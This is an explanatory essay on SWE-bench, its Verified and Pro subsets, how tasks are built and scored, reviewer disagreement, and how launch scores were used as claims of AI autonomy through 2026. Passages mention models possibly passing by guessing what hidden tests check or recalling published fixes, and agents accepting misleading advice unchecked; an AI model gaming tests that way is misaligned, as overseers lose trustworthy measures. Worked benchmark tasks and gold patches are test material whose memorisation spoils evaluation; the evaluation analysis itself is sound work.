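# SWE-bench and academic coding benchmarks as measures of AI autonomy

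## What SWE-bench asks and how it marks an answer

SWE-bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers) for AI systems that write software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took its 2,294 problems from the histories of open-source projects. In each case, someone had reported a fault or asked for a feature, and a programmer had later written code that dealt with it. The AI system gets the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. Automated tests then check whether that fix works.

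AI developers have since quoted SWE-bench scores when launching new models, and the scores also appear in safety assessments and in forecasts of AI systems doing AI research. People who use the scores this way are inferring a model's ability to work alone from its ability to repair code. The benchmark's creators, who were at Princeton and the University of Chicago, encouraged this inference when they wrote that progress on SWE-bench would be a step towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". How far the inference holds depends first on what a task contains and what counts as solving it.

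Most of the vocabulary comes from GitHub, the website where these projects keep their code. A repository contains all of a project's files and the record of past changes. An issue is a bug report or feature request posted on the project's page. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers review and may merge into the project. The change is written as a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove, which to add, and where. Projects use unit tests to catch mistakes. These are small programs that run a piece of the code on a known input and check the result.

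The gold patch is the human-written fix that the project merged. The hidden tests, which are not shown to the model, determine whether a submitted patch counts as correct. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies it with files, runs its commands and returns the results. The resolved rate, which is what people mean by a "SWE-bench score", is the share of tasks on which a system's patch passes all the required tests.

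### From pull requests to tasks

Jimenez and colleagues looked for projects among the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, reasoning that heavily used software tends to have good documentation and working tests. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 repositories and filtered them twice.

The first filter used only the records. It kept pull requests that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that edited a file with a word like "test" in its path. To find resolved issues, a script searched each pull request's title, description and commit messages for phrases like "fixes #24". The filter left 11,407 candidates. For each one, the edits to test files became the hidden tests, all other changes became the gold patch, and the issue's title and body became the task description.

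The second filter involved running the code. The researchers built a working installation by hand for every release version of every project. For each candidate, they restored the code to its state before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They discarded candidates that would not install or run. They also discarded those whose first run produced errors suggesting that the tests called a function or class that did not exist yet, because a solver would have had to guess the name its original author picked.

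About one candidate in five got through, or 2.5% of the pull requests collected at the start.

| Repository | Purpose | Pull requests | After first filter | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Web framework | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | Computer algebra | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Sphinx | Documentation generator | 4,931 | 645 | 187 |
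| Matplotlib | Plotting | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| pytest | Testing framework | 5,147 | 750 | 119 |
| xarray | Labeled data arrays | 3,416 | 812 | 110 |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| Pylint | Code checker | 3,848 | 787 | 57 |
| Requests | Web requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 |
| seaborn | Statistical charts | 1,004 | 203 | 22 |
| Flask | Small web framework | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| Total | | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

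Django supplies 37% of the tasks, and Django and SymPy together supply 54%, so the resolved rate on SWE-bench largely measures performance on two mature Python projects. The filters also exclude changes that nobody wrote a test for and decisions to leave the code alone.

The average task gives the model an issue of 195 words and a codebase of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The average gold patch edits 32.8 lines across 1.7 files, but a few very large patches raise the average line count. The median patch edits about 15 lines, usually within a single function.

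Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so the benchmark's maintainers also publish a 300-task subset called SWE-bench Lite. According to the SWE-bench website, they removed tasks with images, outside links or descriptions under 40 words. They also removed any task whose gold patch edits more than one file, has more than three separate blocks of edits, or creates or deletes a file, along with tasks whose tests check the wording of error messages. They then sampled from what was left, which covers 11 of the 12 repositories. The website describes Lite as preserving the original's spread of difficulty. That is hard to square with a rule that excludes every fix spanning two files, and a score on Lite is best read as a score on small, self-contained repairs. (The subset behind most later headlines is a different one, the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024.)

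### The marking rule

The two runs of the tests sort them into groups. For task *i*, let *F* be the set of tests that fail before the gold patch and pass after it, and let *P* be the set that pass both times. The dataset stores these lists under the names FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS. The tests in *F* show whether the patch deals with the issue, and those in *P*, the regression tests, show whether it has broken something that used to work. For a submitted patch *p*:

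resolved(*i*, *p*) = 1 if every test in *F* and every test in *P* passes with *p* applied; otherwise 0.

The resolved rate is the average of this value over all the tasks.

To mark an answer, the evaluation software restores the original code, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the test files. If the patch does not apply, the software tries to repair its formatting, and if that fails too, the task scores 0. A test missing from the results counts as a failure. The software ignores tests that failed both before and after the gold patch, and tests that the gold patch broke.

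SWE-bench gives no partial credit. A patch that fixes the reported fault but breaks one older test scores the same as no patch at all. The marking is strict in that respect but lenient in how much it tests. The median task has just one test in *F* and 51 in *P*, and the tests in *P* come only from the test files that the original pull request edited, so damage elsewhere in a 400,000-line project can go unnoticed. Jimenez and colleagues also acknowledged that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code, and they often found model-written code less thorough, efficient or readable than the human version.

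### One task worked through

One small task, django__django-11099, involves the regular expression that Django uses to check new usernames. A regular expression is a pattern that describes which strings to allow. This one was `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the string, the brackets list the permitted characters, the `+` after them means "one or more of these", and the `$` marks the end.

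Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the pattern's last character, `$`, also matches in Python just before a line break at the end of a string. A username followed by an invisible line break would therefore get through. Grosse suggested using `\A` for the start and `\Z` for the end, which do not have this quirk, and named the file that needed the change. Django's fix kept `^` at the start and changed only the end, so both of its username patterns, one for plain ASCII names and one for international names, now read `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

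Two tests, test_ascii_validator and test_unicode_validator, check the fix. In a later copy of the test file, Debian's *test_validators.py*, each one runs through a list of good usernames and a list of bad ones, which includes "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The test passes only if Django raises an error for every bad name. The old code raises no error for the name with the line break, so both tests fail. Both pass on the repaired code, which puts them in *F*. The same file also tests Django's password rules, such as rejecting "godzilla" as too common. Those tests pass before and after the fix and act as regression tests, so a patch that fixed the username check but accepted "godzilla" as a password would score zero.

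A solution does not have to match the gold patch. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) describes an AI agent that attempted this task by replacing both ends of the pattern, as Grosse had proposed, and checked the result with its own script. `^` and `\A` behave identically with Django's settings, so the two patches accept and reject the same usernames and get the same test results.

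The example also shows how much help an issue can contain. Grosse's report gives the cause, the file and nearly the finished code. Other issues describe only a symptom, so the model has to find the cause among thousands of files.

### The first results

The 2023 experiments used a much simpler setup than people use today. The model received one prompt, containing instructions, the issue, some files from the project and an example of a patch, and it returned one patch. It could not browse the repository or run anything.

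Whole codebases would not fit in a prompt, so Jimenez and colleagues had to choose which files to include. Their main method was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. With room for 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), BM25 found every file the gold patch edits in about 40% of tasks and none of them in about half. For comparison, the researchers also ran an "oracle" version that supplied exactly the files the gold patch edits. They called this less realistic because an engineer starting on a bug does not know where the fix will go.

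Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of tasks with BM25 and 4.8% with the oracle. OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers tried on only a quarter of the tasks to save money, resolved none with BM25 and 1.74% with the oracle. The researchers also trained their own model, SWE-Llama, on 19,000 issues and fixes from 37 other repositories. Its larger version resolved 4.0% with the oracle, close to Claude 2's rate. But Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved, so two systems with similar rates could be good at rather different things.

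Finding the right place in the code was one obstacle. Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22% when its context grew from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, even though the larger selection of files more often included the right ones. When the researchers cut the oracle files down to the lines around the true edit, its score rose from 4.8% to 5.9%. It still failed on more than nine tasks in ten, so trouble finding the right code was only part of the problem.

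Many attempts failed because the model did not write a valid patch. In the oracle setting, 1,078 of Claude 2's patches applied to the code, equal to 47% of the number of tasks. Of these, 110 resolved their task. Another 471 made none of the failing tests pass but did no measurable harm, while 436 fixed nothing and broke something that had worked. Near misses were uncommon. Claude 2's patches were also less than half as long as the matching gold patches, and the researchers saw models write basic Python from scratch where the project already had a suitable function. In one Sphinx task, SWE-Llama edited the correct function but assumed a configuration setting was always on, so its patch failed a test with the setting off.

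These figures are now out of date. They come from models that had no running environment in which to test and revise a fix, and SWE-bench suggested at the time that having one might help. SWE-bench reports that SWE-agent, a later system from the same group that worked along these lines, scored 12.47%.

### Real issues instead of exercises

The standard coding test of the time was HumanEval, which OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each of its 164 problems gives the model the opening line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, then checks the answer with an average of 7.7 tests. Jimenez and colleagues objected that such problems are self-contained and need only a few lines of code. A working programmer has to move through a large codebase and understand how functions in different files depend on one another, sometimes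 only to find one small error. Top scores on existing benchmarks had also become too high to show where the best models fell short.

Using real issues had practical advantages too. The projects had already written the tests, so marking needed no human judge, and the collection procedure could be run again on newer issues to produce tasks that no model had seen in training. HumanEval had instead guarded against memorized answers with handwritten problems, because the models it was built to test had trained on a large share of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. SWE-bench returned to GitHub for realism and relied on the option of collecting new tasks to limit memorization. That works only if people keep collecting them and stop citing results on the old set.

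Drawing tasks from realistic material does not make them a representative sample of a programmer's job. *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that neither HumanEval nor SWE-bench necessarily reflects competence in everyday software engineering, and conjectures that machine-learning researchers favor large benchmarks that a computer can score. SWE-bench's filters support this view, since they keep only software work that comes with tests.

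### Which parts of autonomy a task can show

Researchers use "autonomy" in more than one way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which developers choose to design an agent to run without user involvement. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) focuses on whether a system can carry out decisions without human oversight. The 2023 baselines were highly autonomous by either standard, because nobody intervened between the prompt and the patch, but they failed at least 95% of the time. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy from capability, which it equates with benchmark performance, and recommends measuring how much user involvement an agent requests.

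Safety assessments and forecasts are concerned with what a system could accomplish if people left it to itself, so for them autonomy means the ability to carry out long, open-ended work without human help or correction. SWE-bench tests part of this ability, because the system must find the relevant code in a large, unfamiliar project, work out what is wrong and make an edit that holds up, all without help. But the work is rarely long, given a median fix of 15 lines, and it is hardly open-ended.

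The system does not choose the task. By the time an issue reaches the benchmark, a user has noticed a problem and written it up, and maintainers have accepted a solution. Every task therefore has a fix that a test can detect, which an engineer deciding what to work on next can't assume.

The system also doesn't set the standard for finished work. It can write its own checks, as the agent in Johnson and Helm's example did, and it has to decide when to stop. But the hidden tests determine whether the patch is good enough, and no reviewer sends it back. When the username fix was reviewed, a participant named Tim noticed that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. A contributor found that `^` already handled that case and restored it, which is why the merged patch differs from Grosse's proposal.

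The system also cannot ask questions, and it seldom has to deal with a person who is wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, measured what happens when it does. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, removed any diagnosis or fix from the original report, and inserted a confident but mistaken suggestion, such as a wrong file or a wrong cause. The code and the tests stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 90.0% to 75.5% and GPT 5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%. The model that wrote the bad advice had seen the gold patch, so its suggestions may have been more misleading than an ordinary user's. Still, the agents could have checked the advice against the code, and they often accepted it without doing so. A general warning about misguided requests barely helped on these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10.9% of its original score without the warning and 11.1% with it.

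## How OpenAI and human reviewers made the Verified subset

SWE-bench's filters established that each task would run and that the gold patch passed its tests, but not that someone who had read only the issue could write a patch that passed. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers check this by hand, and the 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's reason was safety. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models, had a category for model autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of that category's Medium risk level. Impossible tasks make scores too low, so a developer may underestimate a model's capabilities, which is more dangerous in a safety assessment than overestimating them.

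OpenAI had noticed three faults in SWE-bench. Some tests were so specific, or so unrelated to the issue, that correct fixes failed them. Many issue descriptions were too vague. The environments were also hard to set up, so tests sometimes failed regardless of the patch.

The task scikit-learn__scikit-learn-14520 has the first two faults. A user noticed that a text-processing tool accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. A programmer could reasonably have made the setting work, but the maintainers chose to phase it out, and the hidden test requires a warning in their exact words, down to the version numbers. They settled on those words in the pull request discussion, which the model is not given.

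The SWE-bench authors worked with OpenAI on the release. Jimenez and Yang are among the announcement's 16 authors, and the SWE-bench website describes the subset as a collaboration. The two groups also built new evaluation software that runs each task in a Docker container, a package with the system files and libraries the task needs. This fixed most of the third fault, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, still leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks.

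### What the reviewers did

OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience and gave them 1,699 tasks, drawn at random from the original 2,294. To qualify, the developers had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labeled carefully. They were not necessarily experts in the projects, though they had time to get to know the code. Three developers read each task separately. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total labor at about 2,265 hours, or a little under half an hour per reading.

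OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told reviewers to imagine they were experienced engineers who had full access to the code but could not ask anyone for clarification. They could not follow links or read the discussion below the issue. They then scored the issue and the tests from 0 to 3 and explained each score in at least 100 characters.

| Score | Is the issue clear enough? | Would all reasonable fixes pass the tests? |
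|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | All possible solutions pass |
| 1 | There are gaps, but one sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass; unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | It is vague, with room for ambiguity | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

The reviewers also estimated how long a fix would take, rated their own confidence, and could flag any other serious problem.

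OpenAI combined the three reviews of each task by taking the worst score. It removed a task if any reviewer scored it 2 or 3 on either question or flagged another serious problem. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution. At least 31% must have had both faults, because OpenAI discarded only 68.3% of the tasks. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI included as many of the longer tasks as it could and sampled the rest at random to reach 500.

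### How far the reviewers agreed

The share of tasks discarded depends heavily on letting a single reviewer veto a task. At least one reviewer called the issue too vague in about 650 tasks, but *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a re-examination of OpenAI's released labels, found that all three reviewers agreed on only 61. At least one reviewer objected to the tests in roughly 1,040 tasks, and all three agreed on 321 of them.

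Oliva and colleagues measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on a set of labels. OpenAI's reviewers reached 0.24 on the clarity of issues and 0.41 on the tests. Oliva and colleagues then had seven software-engineering researchers answer the same questions about 840 tasks from another collection, with two readers per task. The researchers spent about 882 hours and met weekly to discuss conflicts, but they never reached 0.67 either. Careless reviewing is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low scores. Competent engineers seem to disagree about what counts as a clear request or a fair test.

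*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) applied OpenAI's guidelines to tasks in other programming languages, but had two annotators agree on one label. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, or 66%, about twice OpenAI's rate. The tasks were different, so OpenAI's rule that a single annotator could veto a task may not explain the whole gap.

The veto made sense for OpenAI's purpose, since losing a good task matters little when there are plenty, and OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous. But the veto could not catch a fault that all three reviewers missed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* identified tests that all three had passed even though they required an exact error message that the issue never gave. OpenAI's instructions had named this problem as one of the most common. The re-examination dropped 148 of the roughly 660 tasks whose tests had unanimous approval, either for this reason or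 because its own two reviewers could not agree.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked the labels by giving two AI models the issue and the tests and asking whether every reasonable fix would pass. Of 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had unanimously rejected for unfair tests alone, the models rejected 65, which supports the reviewers' clearest rejections. But the models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified, or 23%. In a separate check on tasks that people and AI systems had both treated as fair, the models wrongly flagged only 4%.

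In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated a much lower share of invalid tasks, 5% to 10%. They inspected 40 tasks that five leading systems had all failed, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated. They therefore looked for faults mainly where systems fail, whereas Aggarwal and Hu also counted tests that would reject a reasonable fix even if most systems happened to write the accepted one. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that many of the tasks its models kept failing still had faulty tests or descriptions.

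### How long the tasks would take a person

The time estimates assume an experienced engineer who has spent a few hours learning the code. If an issue was too vague to solve, reviewers were to assume that someone had already clarified it. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a later paper by the SWE-bench team, gives the percentage of issues at each time estimate before and after the review. The last column below is calculated from those percentages.

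| Estimated time | Share of the 1,699 reviewed tasks | Share of Verified | Tasks in Verified | Reviewed tasks that ended up in Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | 194 | about 47% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | 261 | about 29% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% | 42 | about 13% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% | 3 | about 6% |

The review was meant to make the benchmark fairer, but it also removed most of the long tasks, which matter most for autonomy, even though OpenAI tried to keep them. A big change tends to introduce new names, messages and behavior, and the tests may check details that the issue's writer could not have predicted. In the labels that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* retained, gold patches averaged 78 lines where all three reviewers had rejected the tests and 14 lines where all three had approved them.

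The estimates rank tasks better than they predict completion times. Tasks with longer estimates tend to need larger fixes. Brand and Denain found that fixes in the first three time bands changed an average of 5, 14 and 50 lines. They also described a small trial by METR, an organization that compares AI systems with people on timed tasks. Four fixes labeled "under 15 minutes" took METR's engineers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Those engineers may not have known the code as well as the engineers the label was meant for, and four tasks is a very small sample.

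Older models' results closely followed the difficulty ranking. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 73% of the shortest tasks, 48% of the next band and 14% of the 1-to-4-hour tasks. By September 2026 the pattern no longer held for the top models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 97%, 95% and 98% of the tasks in those bands.

Unfair tests account for some of the apparent difficulty. Aggarwal and Hu flagged tests as unfair in 13% of the shortest tasks, 25% of the next band and 58% of those over an hour. If the flags are right, a system that passes nearly all the long tasks is often supplying details the issue leaves out. It could guess them, infer them from the surrounding code, or reproduce them from its training data.

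### Fairer tasks or easier ones

GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified, both times using Agentless, the best open-source scaffold that OpenAI tried. Verified had a smaller share of impossible tasks and a larger share of short ones, and either change would raise the score.

The figures in the table limit how much the extra short tasks can explain. Suppose GPT-4o's success rate within each time band had stayed the same. The band that grew most, the shortest, went from 24.5% of tasks to 38.8%, so the new mix could have raised the score to at most

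16% × (38.8 / 24.5) ≈ 25%.

Even that would require GPT-4o to have solved only the shortest tasks. At least eight points of the rise must have had another cause. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, but chance alone would rarely change a score on 500 tasks by that much.

OpenAI averaged results over several scaffolds and compared success rates within each time band. Rates were higher on Verified than on the original set, most clearly in the two shortest bands. They barely differed between the original set and SWE-bench Lite, the earlier 300-task subset. OpenAI concluded that scores rose on Lite because its tasks were easier, and on Verified because infeasible tasks had been removed.

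That is probably right for most of the rise, but the comparison can't fully separate the effect of fairer tasks from the effect of easier ones. Reviewers had to set vagueness aside when they estimated times, so a five-line fix for a muddled complaint went into the "under 15 minutes" band. Removing that task raises the band's success rate, whether the task was impossible or only took some thought to interpret. The benchmark has to exclude requests with several reasonable interpretations, since its tests accept only one and the model cannot ask which is meant. But engineers get such requests all the time, as Brand and Denain pointed out, and a system that works alone has to handle them. Verified therefore covers a narrower kind of work than the original set, though its score is more accurate.

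### What nobody asked the reviewers

OpenAI asked reviewers about faults that make scores too low. The instructions' section on tests was headed "False Negatives", meaning correct fixes that fail. There was no matching section on weak tests, which check so little that a wrong patch passes. A test that accepted every patch could be rated 0, the best score, because it would also accept every correct one. Reviewers could report tests that were easy to cheat under "other issues", but OpenAI did not ask them to try writing a wrong patch that passed.

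The clarity question also did not screen out solution leakage, where the task itself contains the answer, because an issue that spells out the fix is very clear. One of the 500 tasks is the Django username task, whose bug report gives nearly the finished code. Brand and Denain do not count this as a flaw, because real bug reports often suggest fixes and many projects ask for them. But a model that copies a suggested fix has not shown that it could find the cause alone.

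Reviewers also could not tell whether a model had seen a task in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI warned in the announcement that large models were likely to be contaminated, since the tasks came from public GitHub pages. Half of the issues in Verified date from 2020 or earlier, well before GPT-4o's training data cutoff of October 2023.

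## Reported scores in model launches, 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench scores appeared in advertising before SWE-bench Verified existed. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an AI agent for writing software, as "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer" and reported a record SWE-bench score alongside that slogan.

### Devin's 13.86%

The models in the 2023 experiments received one prompt and returned one patch. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a browser, so it could run its code, read the errors and try again. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of issues, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system.

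Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gave the details three days later. To save time, the company had run Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, and Devin resolved 79 of 570 tasks. Each run had a 45-minute limit, and Devin got no human input beyond a standard prompt and the issue. Cognition deleted each project's later history and its link to GitHub so that Devin could not download the real fix. Staff also read the successful runs to check that Devin had not found the fix online. The company published Devin's patches, which let anyone rerun the tests.

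Devin's score is approximate because it attempted only a quarter of the tasks. On all 2,294, it would probably have scored between 11% and 16%. SWE-agent, the SWE-bench group's system, scored 12.47%, so the two may have been about equally good.

The sevenfold jump from 1.96% is harder to interpret because it compares a whole product with a bare model. Claude 2 got that score when it worked from files picked by a keyword search and could not run anything. Devin had better tools, more time and perhaps a better model. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, said Cognition had disclosed little about the technology, including which models it used. It called the score "not outstanding", though well above the other published results, which did not yet include newer models such as Claude 3. Cognition credited Devin's ability to iterate, noting that 72% of successful runs took more than ten minutes.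 That is plausible, but the company did not say how many of the failed runs took that long.

Cognition also noticed that nobody could get a perfect score without cheating. For example, one Django task required an exact error message that was not in the issue. When the company showed Devin the tests for 100 sampled tasks, Devin solved 23% of the tasks.

Most of these details were lost as others repeated the score. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, wrote that Devin resolves 13.9% of real-world GitHub issues, far more than GPT-4's 1.7% or Claude 2's 4.8%. It didn't mention that Devin was tested on only a sample of the benchmark, or that the other two models had received the right files in their prompts. The second omission, if anything, understates Devin's advantage.

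### Why developers settled on this benchmark

By August 2024 the best agents on the SWE-bench leaderboard had scored 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite. OpenAI then released SWE-bench Verified, which it said superseded both. In 2026 OpenAI said Verified had become a standard metric in frontier model releases. The Decoder said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were competing for small leads on it.

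Cognition chose SWE-bench for two of the advantages its creators claimed, automatic marking and real code. Automatic marking also means that a company launching a model doesn't need people to read hundreds of patches.

The low starting score probably mattered as much, because a benchmark that begins at 2% gives each new release room to set a record. The public leaderboard ranked start-ups, university groups and the largest laboratories together. A lot of money was also at stake. Contrary Research put 2024 investment in companies building autonomous software development tools at $8.2 billion, and "fixes this share of real GitHub issues" is an easy claim for a buyer to understand. Verified added OpenAI's endorsement and cut the set to 500 tasks, which made it cheaper to run.

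All of these factors made the score easy to produce and promote, and they would have done so even if it predicted nothing about a model's ability to work alone.

### From 33% to 95.5%

The SWE-bench Verified series began with GPT-4o, which scored 33.2% in August 2024. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a score of 72.5%. Progress then slowed, and OpenAI reported that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks, in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI had published the lower figure for GPT-5. *Claude Opus 4.6 Review 2026*, a post on baeseokjae's personal blog, attributes the higher one to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported its score as 80%.

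The leads had become tiny by then. The same blog called Claude Opus 4.6 the new SWE-bench leader and described its 80.8% as "an incremental step up" from its predecessor, although the predecessor had scored higher, at 80.9%. One task on Verified is worth 0.2 points, so a gap of 0.1 points is half a task and can only arise when a developer averages several runs.

OpenAI suspected that the slowdown came more from the benchmark than from the models. On February 23, 2026, it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, citing faulty tests and memorized solutions. The plateau was already ending. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June with 95.5%. R&D World, a trade magazine, collected both figures from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which developers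 report a model's test results and safety checks.

| Date | System | Score | Tasks | How it ran | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | SWE-bench | One prompt, one patch | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Mar 2024 | Devin | 13.86% | 570 from SWE-bench | Cognition's agent, 45-minute limit | Cognition |
| Aug 2024 | Leaderboard's top agent | 20% | SWE-bench | Agent not named | OpenAI |
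| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified | Agentless scaffold, one run | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | Verified | Anthropic's own test | Anthropic |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 from Verified | OpenAI's own test | OpenAI |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Verified | Anthropic's own test | baeseokjae |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 80% | Verified | OpenAI's own test | SiliconANGLE |
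| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified | Anthropic's own test | R&D World |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Verified | Anthropic's own test | R&D World |

The rows do not form one continuous series because the tasks switch from SWE-bench to Verified partway down, two scores cover only part of a set, and the scaffold changes. Much of the jump from 20% to 33.2% within a month comes from the switch to Verified. GPT-4o, which scored 33.2% on Verified, had scored 16% on the original set with the same scaffold.

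The later jump, from 80.9% to 93.9%, is on a single task set and amounts to 65 more tasks solved. It is far too large to be noise, but the scores alone do not show whether the models got better at repairing code, guessing what the tests check, or recalling the published fixes.

SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's set of longer tasks in several programming languages, went through the same cycle faster. Developers moved to Pro as models neared the ceiling of older tests, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on Pro when the model launched. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July 2026, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

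For a while, launches quoted scores on both sets of real issues. GPT-5.2 fixed 80% of the issues in one set and 55.6% in the other, while Mythos 5 fixed 95.5% and 80.3%. Neither percentage can be the share of software engineering the model can do, since the score changes by 15 to 25 points depending on the choice of tasks.

### "Autonomous" and "software engineering"

Launch material has often encouraged that reading anyway. In his post, Wu presented Devin as able to do engineering work "requiring thousands of decisions" and showed it fixing a SymPy bug from SWE-bench. He wrote that Devin set up the code environment by itself in that demonstration, but Cognition's staff set up the Python environment before the scored runs. Those runs also had a 45-minute limit, so they cannot show much about projects that take days.

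Careful writers also describe these benchmarks as tests of autonomy. OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified measured "autonomous software engineering", both when it released the benchmark and when it abandoned it. The Decoder described SWE-bench Pro as a test of solving real software engineering tasks "without help".

"Without help" is accurate in that nobody steps in between the issue and the patch, but it leaves out the people who had already found the problem and decided to fix it. "Software engineering" is also broader than what the benchmark scores, since a patch can pass the tests without being code that a maintainer would accept or that the next programmer will understand.

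In its more recent launches, Anthropic has based its claims about autonomy on other evidence. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could "work autonomously for longer" than its earlier models. For software, it cited a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 had migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This is much closer to what people mean by autonomy than a 15-line fix, but it is a single customer's account, with no count of failed attempts and no way for anyone else to repeat it. SWE-bench can be rerun by anyone, but its tasks are too small to support the claim that a model can work autonomously for longer.

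### What launches report now

By autumn 2026 the main launch tables no longer listed either SWE-bench set. OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes neither. It reports coding scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model works at a command line (57.9%), DeepSWE (74.1%), two versions of FrontierCode 1.1 (64.5% and 53.3%), and a set OpenAI calls "Internal Database Migration Tasks" (63.9%). It also cites an index of coding agents compiled by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm.

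*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model released in November, also omits both sets from its benchmark table. The table's coding rows are FrontierCode 2.0 (49.1%) and FrontierSWE v2 (69.9%). The table also includes the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on it, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is missing, but a scientific offshoot of it is included. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with finished projects rather than scores. These include software migrations that the company's engineers had considered infeasible.

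OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol on November 17, and the coding result that reached the press was also on FrontierCode 2.0. Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to an OpenAI statement reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

FrontierCode tests whether a patch works and whether it meets the standards of a good production codebase. It was made by Cognition, which used a SWE-bench score to promote Devin at launch. Cognition still sells Devin, and on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, it announced that it was adding the model to the product. One of the main tests that model developers quote is therefore now written by one of their customers. As a customer, Cognition has good reason to want an informative test, but it also has a commercial interest in the results.

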